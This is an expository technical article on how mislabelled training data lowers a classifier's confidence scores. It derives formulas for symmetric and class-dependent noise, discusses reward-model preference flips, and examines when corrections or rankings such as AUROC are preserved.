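# How mislabelled training data changes a classifier's confidence scores

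## Confidence scores and label noise

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as scans into diagnoses or customer messages into departments. It learns from labelled examples, and with each answer it usually returns a confidence score, a number for how sure it is. Most large datasets contain some wrong labels. This *label noise* can lower a classifier's accuracy, and it also changes the confidence scores, which matters wherever people act on them. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes how, in medical imaging, a physician reviews the images on which the model has low confidence. If label noise has distorted the scores, the physician may get too many images, or the wrong ones.

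A classifier trained on partly wrong labels should give lower confidence scores, and the size of the drop can often be calculated in advance. For many kinds of noise, there is no similar reason to expect the scores to get worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. Whether real networks behave this way has to be tested, and understanding the evidence requires defining a few terms first.

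### From logits to a score

For each input, a neural network with N classes computes N raw numbers z₁, …, z_N, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

Take three classes with logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities come to 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier answers with the first class. A *confidence score* is any number that a model attaches to its answer and that is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. By default it is the largest of the probabilities, here 0.844. There are common alternatives:

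- Margin: the largest probability minus the second largest, here 0.730.
- Entropy: −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class holds all the probability and greatest when the classes share it evenly, so that low entropy means high confidence.
- Energy: −log Σ exp(z_k), which skips the softmax and works on the logits directly; again, lower means more confident.

A classifier has good *calibration* if its scores match its accuracy at every level, so that answers with a score of 0.844, for example, are right 84.4% of the time. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this standard definition. The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration. A model is over-confident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and under-confident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy. *Separation* is the degree to which correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones, regardless of the scores'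 absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

A model can be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly, or the reverse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but doesn't change the ranking.

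### How labels go wrong

Annotators mis-click, tire, or lack the expertise a task needs. Physicians disagree about the same scan, and Penso adds that software that extracts diagnoses from written radiology reports also makes errors. The *noise rate*, e, is the share of examples with a wrong label, and it can be large. CIFAR-10N is a set of human labels for small photographs in ten classes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that its noise rate is 9.0%, 17.2% or 40.2%, depending on which version of the annotators' answers is used.

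A label can be wrong only if a right one exists, and some inputs have no right label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, for example, concerns tasks where competent people choose different plausible answers. Most research on label noise assumes instead that each example has one true class, and distinguishes three kinds of noise by what the errors depend on.

In *symmetric noise*, the error rate is the same for every example, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, as when an annotator misclicks at random. In *class-dependent noise* (many papers call it "asymmetric"), the true class affects both how often labels are wrong and which wrong labels appear. For example, an annotator who cannot tell ravens from crows labels many ravens "crow" but labels flamingos correctly. *Input-dependent noise* also varies with the individual example, so a blurred photograph of a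 raven is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

A *transition matrix* T describes the first two kinds completely. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j, so each row adds up to one. Under symmetric noise every diagonal entry is 1 − e and every other entry is e/(N − 1). With five classes and e = 0.2, that means 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.05 everywhere else. Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, sets such a matrix beside this class-dependent one:

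| True class | labelled cat | labelled dog | labelled car | labelled dock | labelled rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| car | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the five classes are equally common, the noise rate here is also 20%, but every rock is labelled correctly, while 40% of docks are labelled "rock". The overall noise rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed, which affects what a model learns. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted a fifth of a text classifier's training labels in two ways. Symmetric noise lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when each wrong label named the option that cleanly trained models most readily confuse with the right one. Each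 figure comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also identified the confusable pairs from the test items, which may exaggerate the gap.

No single matrix can describe input-dependent noise, because a blurred image of a raven and a sharp one would need different rows. A matrix suffices only if the recorded label is independent of the input given the true class. Human errors break this condition, and they are also far from symmetric. In CIFAR-100N, a companion set with a hundred classes in twenty groups of five, Li and colleagues report that 35% of the wrong labels are from the same group as the true class. Under symmetric noise, the figure would be about 4%, since only 4 of the 99 wrong classes are in that group.

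Experimenters prefer to inject noise themselves because they then know which labels are wrong. Some try to make the artificial errors more realistic. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) trains a reference network, counts how often it confuses each pair of classes, and makes the more frequent confusions more likely as label errors. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) includes synthetic noise that depends on the input, reasoning that visually ambiguous images are mislabelled at a different rate from other images, even within the same class.

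### When 30% is not 30%

Papers use the term "symmetric noise" for two different procedures, as *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out. In the first, the experimenter picks a share of the examples and gives each a label drawn only from the wrong classes. In the second, the experimenter draws the new label from all N classes, including the true one, so some of the "corrupted" examples keep their correct label. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses the second procedure.

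If ρ is the stated share and the draw is from all N classes, each selected example has a chance of 1/N of landing on its own class again. The noise rate in the sense of actually wrong labels is therefore

e = ρ (N − 1)/N

When replacement labels are drawn uniformly from all classes, including the correct one, a stated noise rate of 30% mislabels only 15% of examples with two classes, 27% with ten and 29.7% with a hundred. Anyone who compares a measured fall in confidence with a predicted one has to base the prediction on the actual rate of mislabelling. Otherwise, the confidence of a network that behaves as predicted will seem to have fallen too little.

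Redrawing every label at random from all classes leaves labels that carry no information about the input, whereas replacing every label with a wrong one still gives the network information about which class the input does not belong to. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced every label in a set of handwritten digits with a wrong one. Test accuracy dropped to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy that low is hard to reach unless the network has learned something about the correct classes.

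### What cross-entropy training aims at

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one training example the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the label y in the dataset. The true class does not appear in this formula, so if the dataset labels a cat as a dog, the loss falls as the network gives "dog" a higher probability.

Suppose now that many training examples look just like some input x, and that a share q_k of them carry the label k. The average loss on these examples is

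−Σ q_k log p_k = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The network cannot affect the first term on the right, the entropy of the recorded labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the recorded labels. If 80% of such images are labelled "cat" and 20% "dog", the average loss is 0.500 at a predicted cat probability of 0.8. It rises to 0.545 at 0.9 and to 0.929 at 0.99, even if every image shows a cat.

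Statisticians call a loss with this property a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading probability forecasts under which no forecast does better on average than the true distribution of the outcomes. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome coded as ones and zeros. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. In the example above, 0.51 for "cat" scores the same as 0.8.

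*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) discusses the mean absolute error, 1 − p_y, as a loss whose best solution stays the same when symmetric noise is added. On the images with the 80/20 labels, its average is 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the probability for "cat", and this is smallest at p = 1. A network that minimized this loss would name the right animal with complete certainty despite the noisy labels. The expectation that noisy labels lower confidence therefore applies to training with proper scoring rules, especially cross-entropy.

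Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, draw the consequence for two classes. Cross-entropy training on mislabelled data produces a model of the mislabelled data, and the noise rates tie its probabilities to those of the true classes. With any number of classes, the probability of the recorded label j is

q_j = Σ_i P(true class i | x) T_ij

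which is where the size of the expected fall comes from.

The doubt that remains in such a model is *data uncertainty* (or aleatoric uncertainty), which comes from noise in the data. More examples from the same annotators will not remove it, but Gala notes that better annotators would. *Model uncertainty* (or epistemic uncertainty) comes from what the model has not learned, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

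A network may not reach this aim in practice. A real training set usually contains each photograph only once, with a single label, so a large network can push the loss close to zero by *memorisation*, fitting each training label separately, including the wrong ones. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) explain in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* that once the network reproduces every training label, it can lower the loss further only by scaling up its logits, which drives its confidence towards 100% on new inputs as well as training inputs. Whether noise lowers confidence therefore depends on how long training continues.

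### The standard test

To find out what a given network does, researchers use a simple experiment.

1. Take a dataset with trustworthy labels, and train a reference model on it.
2. Corrupt the training labels with noise of a known type and rate. Leave the test labels alone.
3. Train a second model on the corrupted labels, with everything else unchanged.
4. Run both models on the same test set, split each model's answers into correct and incorrect, and compare the distributions of the scores.

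The last step yields four distributions. If noise lowers the scores of both correct and incorrect answers but the two groups stay separate, the scores can still be used to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If the two groups merge, the scores are no longer useful for this purpose.

Measuring how label noise changes a classifier's confidence requires clean test labels. A model that had learned the noisy training labels perfectly would be perfectly calibrated against test labels with the same noise, and its under-confidence would show only against the true labels. A reference model trained on clean labels is just as important, because networks are not perfectly calibrated even without label noise. Zhao and colleagues found that an image classifier trained on clean labels was over-confident, while its counterpart trained on noisy labels was under-confident. The second model's calibration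 gap alone would therefore understate how far the noise had shifted its confidence.

Khan and Misri's study follows this design. They fine-tuned their classifier on 2,818 short texts, corrupted up to 40% of the labels, and scored every model on 1,065 untouched items. They assigned each training text one random number and changed its label if the number fell below the noise rate, so texts corrupted at a low rate stayed corrupted at every higher one. Noise also leaked into the rows used to adjust the model's probabilities after training. The training program sets aside a tenth of its rows for this adjustment, and in the noisy runs those rows came from the corrupted file. Wrong labels therefore affected the confidence scores of those runs through both the training and the adjustment.

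Test sets assumed to be clean can also contain labelling errors. Gala lists such errors in the test sets of many standard benchmarks, including MNIST's handwritten digits, which were long thought to be free of them. A wrong test label causes a correct answer to be counted as a mistake, often a very confident one, so both calibration and separation look worse than they are.

Research on a related task, finding wrong training labels, uses much the same vocabulary. One of its basic scores is "self-confidence", which *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes as the probability that the model gives to the label in the file. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the model gives 0.95 to "cat" and 0.03 to "dog". Its confidence score is 0.95 and its self-confidence is 0.03. Both scores are appropriate, since the model's answer is right and the label is wrong. Li and colleagues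 report an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 for their own detection method on CIFAR-10N. This is the probability that the method ranks a wrong training label as more suspicious than a right one. It does not measure how well the model's confidence on new photographs separates its correct answers from its mistakes.

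## How far confidence should fall

An ideal learner, with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, predicts probabilities equal to the frequencies of the recorded labels. When some labels are wrong, those frequencies differ from the true class probabilities. For symmetric noise, a short formula gives the difference.

### The formula for symmetric noise

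Let p be the clean probability of a class, meaning the chance that an input truly belongs to it, and let q be the chance that the input carries that class as its recorded label. Under symmetric noise at rate e, an image can end up with the label "cat" in two ways. It may show a cat and have an intact label, which has probability (1 − e)p. Or it may show something else and have a wrong label that happens to be "cat". With N classes, the probability of that is (1 − p)e/(N − 1). The sum is what the ideal learner reports:

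q = (1 − e − e/(N − 1)) p + e/(N − 1)

With ten classes and 20% noise, the formula becomes q = 0.778p + 0.022. A clean probability of 1.00 falls to 0.80, one of 0.95 to about 0.76, and one of 0.60 to about 0.49.

The formula implies a ceiling. Since p is at most 1, q is at most 1 − e (as long as the labels are still more informative than guesses), so the ideal learner reports 0.80 even for an image that nobody could mistake. There is also a fixed point at 1/N, which is easier to see after rearranging:

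q − 1/N = (1 − eN/(N − 1)) (p − 1/N)

Noise shrinks every probability's distance from 1/N by the same proportion. With ten classes, a probability of 0.10 stays where it is, and smaller ones rise, so that 0.02 becomes 0.038. The most confident answers lose the most: 1.00 falls by 20 points, and 0.60 by only 11. The number of classes hardly matters near the top of the scale but makes a difference lower down, as these values for 20% noise show:

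| Clean probability | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Because the formula is linear, it also applies to averages. If a reference model trained on clean labels has a mean confidence of 0.93 on a ten-class test set, 20% noise should bring the mean down to about 0.75. This assumes that the reference model's confidence matches the clean probabilities. If the model is over-confident, the value of p used in the calculation is too high.

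When the experimenter draws replacement labels from all N classes at a stated rate ρ, the formula simplifies to q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ/N. A stated rate of 30% with ten classes therefore gives a maximum of 0.73 instead of 0.70.

The formula no longer gives the true class the highest score once e reaches (N − 1)/N. With ten classes, that is 90%, and q is then 0.1 for every class, whatever the input. Above this threshold, the multiplier is negative and the true class gets the lowest score. Baygorrea and Gomes's digits are an example, since all of them are wrongly labelled.

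Under class-dependent noise, each class has its own ceiling on confidence. With Gala's five-class matrix, the ideal learner's score for the true class on unmistakable examples is 0.7 for cats, 0.6 for docks and 1.0 for rocks. Class-dependent noise can also change which label is most frequent for an input, and therefore which class the learner predicts.

When label noise depends on the input, no single curve links p to q. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, write the general equation with a separate transition matrix T(x) for each input x. They illustrate it with points arranged in concentric rings, one per class, where the chance of a wrong label rises from zero at the bottom of each ring to one at the top. An ideal learner should give the true class a probability of 1.0 at the bottom of a ring and 0.5 at its sides.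 A prediction based on the average noise rate would be wrong in both places.

### Two classes and preference pairs

With two classes the formula becomes

q = (1 − 2e)p + e

Gish and colleagues allow the classes to have different error rates. If labels of class 1 flip with probability γ₁ and labels of class 0 with probability γ₀, the reported probability of class 1 is (1 − γ₁ − γ₀)p + γ₀, where p is the true probability of class 1. With γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₀ = 0, an example that certainly belongs to class 1 gets a probability of 0.7 for that class, while one that certainly belongs to class 0 still gets a probability of 1 for class 0.

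The same formula covers reward models, which give numerical scores to a language model's responses. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are their scores. A pair in which the annotator marked the wrong response is a mislabelled example in a two-class problem. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the probability that the recorded label favours A as q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is the two-class formula with ε as the flip rate. Earlier work assumed one flip rate for all pairs, but Xu and colleagues estimate it for each pair from features such as response length. If a pair's flip rate is 0.5, q is 0.5 for any p, so the label carries no information about which response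 is better.

Flipped pairs shrink score differences considerably. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.20. If 20% of pairs are flipped, the recorded preference drops to 74% and the difference to 1.05. The recorded preference can never exceed 80%, which limits every difference to 1.39. The two-class formula gives the right target for each pair separately, but a reward model can only approximate these targets together, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If both of those leads are 1.05, A leads C by 2.10, but the target from the flipped data is 1.34.

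### A problem with two inputs

In Lemma 3.3, Zhao and colleagues prove what happens to confidence and accuracy when training and test labels have different amounts of noise. Their problem has two equally common inputs, a vector v and its opposite −v. The true class is 1 at v and 0 at −v. In the training data, a share p₊ of the labels at v and a share p₋ of the labels at −v are wrong. In the test data, a share p_test of the labels at each input is wrong. All three shares are below one half.

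The classifier is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function. If it minimises cross-entropy on unlimited training data, then:

- its confidence at v is 1 − p₊;
- its confidence at −v is 1 − p₋;
- its test accuracy at either input is 1 − p_test.

The proof involves only two parameters, the weight a along v and the constant b, because no other weight affects the output. The logit in favour of the correct class is a + b at v and a − b at −v. The classifier can set these two values independently, so we can minimise the loss at each point separately. If the classifier gives class 1 probability s at v, its average loss there is −(1 − p₊) log s − p₊ log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 1 − p₊. The same argument works at −v.

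Suppose p₊ is 0.3, p₋ is 0.1 and the test labels are clean. The best logits are 0.85 at v and 2.20 at −v, which the classifier obtains with a = 1.52 and b = −0.67. Its confidence is 70% at v and 90% at −v, but it is right every time at both. Training noise does not reduce its accuracy because most training labels at each input are still correct.

The lemma is exact because two adjustable numbers are enough to fit two inputs perfectly, and because the classifier has to give the same output for every copy of v, so it cannot memorise the wrong labels among them. Image datasets meet neither condition. Zhao and colleagues attribute the under-confidence of their image classifier, which was trained on noisy labels, to stopping training before the network had fitted every label.

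### Which label the score refers to

When 20% of the training labels in each class are wrong and the test labels are clean, the classifier in the lemma reports a confidence of 0.8 and is always right. That score is the correct probability for the recorded label but is 20 points too low for the true class.

The lower score is defensible because the labels alone don't show which of them are wrong. In the earlier example, 80% of the lookalike images are labelled "cat" and 20% "dog". Perhaps all of them show cats, and a fifth of the labels are wrong. Or perhaps a fifth of them show dogs that look exactly like cats, and every label is right. Both situations produce the same dataset, and in the second a classifier that reported 1.0 for "cat" would be wrong a fifth of the time. The data therefore support only a score of 0.8. A score that is too low is also often the safer mistake. In medical imaging,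 it wastes a physician's time, while a score that is too high can lead to a missed diagnosis.

The argument for undoing the fall in confidence is that the noise is in the training set. An annotator's misclick on an old image doesn't make today's scan any harder to read, so it shouldn't add to the doubt about today's patient. Low scores can also create unnecessary work. Suppose a hospital sends every scan with a score below 0.85 to a physician. With ten possible diagnoses and 20% training noise, an ideal learner never reports more than 0.80, so the physician has to review every scan, even those on which the model is certain to be right. The hospital could lower its threshold to 0.68, the value the formula gives for 0.85, but it would need to know the noise rate, which it could equally well use to correct the scores.

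Whether the hospital should undo the fall in confidence therefore depends mostly on what it knows from outside the training labels. It has good reason to do so if specialists have re-read a sample of the training scans and found that 20% of the labels were accidental errors, but not if it has only the original labels. If the specialists disagree with each other because the scans are ambiguous, the same doubt will apply to new patients, and removing it would make the scores overconfident.

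The situation is different again if the test labels come from the same annotators and contain the same noise, because measured accuracy then falls too. Penso works out by how much. An answer counts as correct if it is right and the test label is intact, or if it is wrong and the test label happens to contain the same error. Under symmetric noise, a true accuracy of A therefore appears as

(1 − e)A + (1 − A)e/(N − 1)

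This is the formula for confidence with A in place of p. In the ten-class example, answers that are truly 95% accurate appear 76% accurate, and the ideal learner also gives them 76% confidence. Measured against these test labels, a model that correctly reports 95% confidence looks overconfident by 19 points.

A larger test set does not solve this problem. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study two-class predictors that can be checked only against fallible annotators. They show that collecting more examples, averaging the annotators' answers or taking a majority vote does not in general remove the bias. Adjusting a model's scores to agree with the annotators can make the scores worse estimates of the truth. On data with human annotations, the choice of reference label could change whether an adjustment appeared to help or harm. Adjustment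 to noisy labels may also explain part of the under-confidence in Khan and Misri's noisy runs, where mean confidence was always below accuracy on the clean test labels.

Errors in test labels matter most for very accurate models, because these models make few real mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares language models' errors on popular benchmarks before and after cleaning. On most of the original benchmarks, wrong labels and bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors, and on one benchmark they accounted for 93%.

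The choice of label also helps to explain why two findings seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues compare confidence with the true labels, and describe networks trained on noisy labels as under-confident. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, compare it with the probabilities of the noisy labels, and find that such networks tend to be over-confident and give probabilities beyond the range that the noise allows. If 20% of the labels are wrong and a network reports 0.9 for an unmistakable cat, its confidence is too high for the recorded label, which has a 0.8 chance of being "cat", and too low for the true label, which is certainly "cat".

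### Undoing the fall

For symmetric noise at a known rate, recovering the clean probability takes one line of algebra:

p = (q − e/(N − 1)) / (1 − e − e/(N − 1))

In the ten-class example, a score of 0.761 converts back to a clean probability of 0.95. For a general transition matrix T, let p and q be the lists of all N clean and recorded probabilities. Then q = Tᵀp, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. If Tᵀ has an inverse, then p = (Tᵀ)⁻¹q, so when T is known, the recorded probabilities determine the clean ones exactly.

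However, Gish and colleagues show that with two classes, the calculation multiplies any error in q by 1/(1 − γ₁ − γ₀). If both error rates are 20%, a 3-point error in the network's score becomes a 5-point error in the corrected one. If both are 49%, the error grows by a factor of 50. The formula also gives an impossible probability, above 1, when the network's score exceeds the ceiling. With ten classes and 20% noise, for example, it turns a score of 0.90 into 1.13.

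Small mistakes in T can even change the predicted class. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example with five classes. The correct matrix yields clean probabilities of 0.15, 0.28, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.02, so the fourth class is the most likely. Changing two entries of the matrix, for a total difference of 2%, yields 0.16, 0.27, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.03, which makes the third class the most likely. The leading classes in this example have similar probabilities, and the same mistake would not change the prediction if one class were clearly ahead.

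In practice T is usually unknown, and then the training data do not determine a single right answer. Suppose that for the clearest cat pictures in a two-class dataset, 80% of the labels are "cat". Symmetric noise allows several explanations:

| Noise rate | Clean probability of "cat" | Share of "cat" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Collecting more images from the same source would only make the last column more precise. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that many combinations of T and clean probabilities produce the same recorded labels, always including one with no noise.

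The data do set an upper limit on the noise rate. In this example it cannot exceed 20%, because a higher rate would push the ceiling below the observed 0.80. Most methods for estimating T set the noise rate at this limit. They assume that every class has *anchor points*, inputs that belong to it with certainty. For an anchor point of class i, the probabilities of the recorded labels are row i of T, so estimating them gives the row directly. Zhang and colleagues justify the choice differently. Label noise never makes the probabilities for two inputs more distinct and usually makes them more alike, so they look for the "cleanest" explanation, the one whose clean probabilities differ most from one input to another.

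The usual procedure takes the input with the highest score for each class and uses the network's probabilities there as a row of T. The resulting noise estimate can be too high or too low. If even the clearest pictures have a clean probability of only 0.90, the estimate is 20% instead of 12.5%, and the corrected scores for those pictures rise to 1.00 rather than 0.90. If the network is over-confident and gives a score of 0.95 where 0.80 is correct, the estimate is only 5%, and the correction leaves most of the fall in confidence in place.

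de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, avoid relying on a single input. For each class, they select a group of inputs that carry that label as consistently as possible, require the group to have a minimum size, and count the labels in it. They prove what they describe as the first error bounds for estimates of T from a finite dataset. Part of the error shrinks as the dataset grows. The rest depends on how close the data come to having anchor points, and if there are none, no amount of data removes it.

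Extra annotators provide information that extra examples do not. According to Hanada and Futami, one annotator's answers are generally not enough to work out that annotator's error rates. Two annotators can be enough if they do better than chance, make their errors independently of each other and of the model's score, and label two groups of examples with different proportions of positives. The six unknowns are then each annotator's two error rates and the proportion of positives in each group. Six measurable frequencies determine them, namely how often the first annotator, the second annotator, and both answer "positive" in each group.

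Input-dependent noise is harder still, because a wide range of clean probabilities can each reproduce the recorded labels when paired with a suitable T(x). Berthon and colleagues therefore also require the probability that each training example's recorded label is correct. They call this probability a "confidence score", although it describes the label and not the classifier's answer. They still have to assume that anchor points exist and that, when a label is wrong, which wrong label appears depends only on the true class.

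## What should be preserved

Correcting the scores requires knowing details about the noise that people often don't know, but many uses of a confidence score don't need the correct value. A hospital that sends its 50 least certain scans to a physician each day only needs to know which 50 those are. Whether label noise preserves the ranking of scans by confidence depends on the type of noise.

### Symmetric noise keeps the order

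Under symmetric noise, the ideal learner outputs q = λp + e/(N − 1), where λ = 1 − e − e/(N − 1). If e is below (N − 1)/N, λ is positive, so q rises with p.

For any two classes i and j of the same input, the constant cancels:

q_i − q_j = λ(p_i − p_j)

The class with the highest clean probability therefore also has the highest reported probability, so the learner gives the same answer as it would without noise. The same subtraction, applied to the top probabilities of two different inputs, shows that the answer with the higher clean score also has the higher reported score. AUROC depends only on which answers are correct and how the scores order them, so it is unchanged on clean test labels.

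Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that the classifier's decisions are preserved for any number of classes. They also trained a small network to tell two classes of points apart, once with clean labels and once with 20% of the labels flipped. On clean test points, the network trained with clean labels was 99.2% accurate, and the one trained with flipped labels was 98.4% accurate but visibly less certain.

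Label noise does change the distance between scores, multiplying it by λ. With ten classes and 20% noise, λ is 0.778, so the gap between scores of 0.95 and 0.60 shrinks from 35 points to 27. At 80% noise, λ is 0.11 and the gap is less than 4 points.

This is why fixed acceptance thresholds fail even though separation is intact. With ten classes and 20% noise, no score exceeds 0.80, and a threshold of 0.75 accepts only answers with a clean probability of at least 0.94. A user who instead accepts the most confident 60% of answers gets the same answers as without the noise. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) makes the general point that the accuracy-coverage curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share accepted, depends only on the ranking of the scores.

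If mislabelling preserves the order of the scores, the fall in confidence can also be reversed. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, drew 10,000 points from a known two-class distribution and distorted the true class probabilities with an increasing curve. They then approximately recovered the probabilities by isotonic regression, which found the non-decreasing function of the distorted values that best fit a set of undistorted labels. Estimates of the best achievable AUC were far from the true value without this step and close to it afterwards. Isotonic regression cannot restore the order of the scores if noise has changed it, because a non-decreasing function never reverses the order of two scores.

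### The choice of score

So far the score has been the largest probability. The margin behaves just as well, because noise multiplies every margin by λ. Entropy can fail. Here are two inputs in a three-class problem, before and after symmetric noise:

| Noise rate | Input 1 | Entropy | Input 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.693 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.819 |
| 40% | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.055 | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 1.053 |

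Without noise, input 1 has the lower entropy because one of its classes is impossible. When noise raises the probability of that class to 0.20, input 2 has the lower entropy. The order reverses at a noise rate of about 32% and is still reversed at 53%. Noise can therefore change a ranking by entropy without changing any decision or any comparison of top probabilities. This cannot happen with two classes, because the largest probability then determines both the margin and the entropy.

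Nothing guarantees that the energy is preserved. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so cross-entropy training doesn't determine the energy.

The way a network lowers its scores can also affect how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) analyses temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number T before the softmax. With two classes this never changes the order of inputs by top probability, but with three or more it can. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and almost 0, and another has 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. At T = 2 their top probabilities become 0.53 and 0.46, so the inputs swap places. Symmetric label noise of 20% would instead give 0.485 and 0.52, which keeps the original order. According to the paper, such swaps should affect very few inputs. Still,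 the ranking may have changed even if mean confidence falls by the predicted amount.

### Different noise rates for different classes

Class-dependent noise can change both the decisions and the order. Suppose annotators record class A as B 40% of the time but always label B correctly. The ideal learner's probability for A is then 0.6 times what it would be with clean labels, and the remaining probability goes to B.

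| Case | Answer and score, clean labels | Answer and score, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% likely to be A | A, 0.95 | A, 0.57 |
| 80% likely to be A | A, 0.80 | B, 0.52 |
| 70% likely to be B | B, 0.70 | B, 0.82 |

The learner now answers A only if the clean probability of A is above 0.83, so its answer changes for every case between 0.50 and 0.83. The answers for the cases in the first and last rows stay the same, but the two cases swap places in the confidence ranking. If a test set contains equal numbers of these two cases, AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.28, which is worse than chance, even though no answers change.

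This is consistent with the well-known result that the AUC has the same optimum under corrupted and clean labels, which *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper by Menon and others with showing first. That AUC measures something else, namely how well the probability of A ranks cases of A above cases of B. In the example, the probability of A falls from 0.95 to 0.57 in the first row and from 0.30 to 0.18 in the last, but the two stay in the right order, and this AUC stays at 0.85. Gish and colleagues show that the order is preserved whenever the two error rates add up to less than one. The order of the confidence scores can change, however, because the score switches from the probability of A to the probability of B when the answer changes, and the noise has lowered one and raised the other.

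The reported probability of A still ranks examples in the right order, so a user who knows the error rates can restore the decisions by moving the threshold. Gish and colleagues give the new threshold as (1 − γ₁ + γ₀)/2, where γ₁ and γ₀ are the error rates for A and B. Here, the learner should answer A whenever its reported probability of A exceeds 0.3.

Even when the best ranking stays the same, its measured AUC falls if the test labels are noisy too. Ushio and colleagues derive how far it falls. With two equally common classes and 20% of labels wrong, a ranking with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of only 0.77.

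With more than two classes, most theory assumes *diagonal dominance*, meaning that an example is more likely to keep its true label than to receive any particular wrong one. *LiLAW* (2025) points out that this can hold even when most labels are wrong. If 60% of the cat pictures have wrong labels spread evenly over nine other classes, each wrong label appears on fewer than 7% of the cat pictures, while 40% are still labelled "cat".

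Papers use similar terms for different conditions. de Juan and colleagues require each label to be more likely on examples of its own class than on examples of any other class. If annotators labelled 60% of A examples as B and every B example correctly, this condition would hold, even though the most common label on A examples would be wrong.

Diagonal dominance preserves every decision if each input belongs to one class with certainty, as Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise*. It isn't enough when classes overlap and inputs can be ambiguous. Gala's five-class matrix is diagonally dominant, but an image that is 70% likely to be a dock and 30% likely to be a rock gets 0.42 for "dock" and 0.58 for "rock", because 40% of docks are labelled "rock".

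Zhu and colleagues also prove that only one form of noise preserves the decisions for every possible set of clean probabilities. At each input, all wrong labels must be equally likely, and the error rate must be the same for every true class and below (N − 1)/N. This is because, when two classes have almost the same clean probability, any noise that favours one of them even slightly can change the decision.

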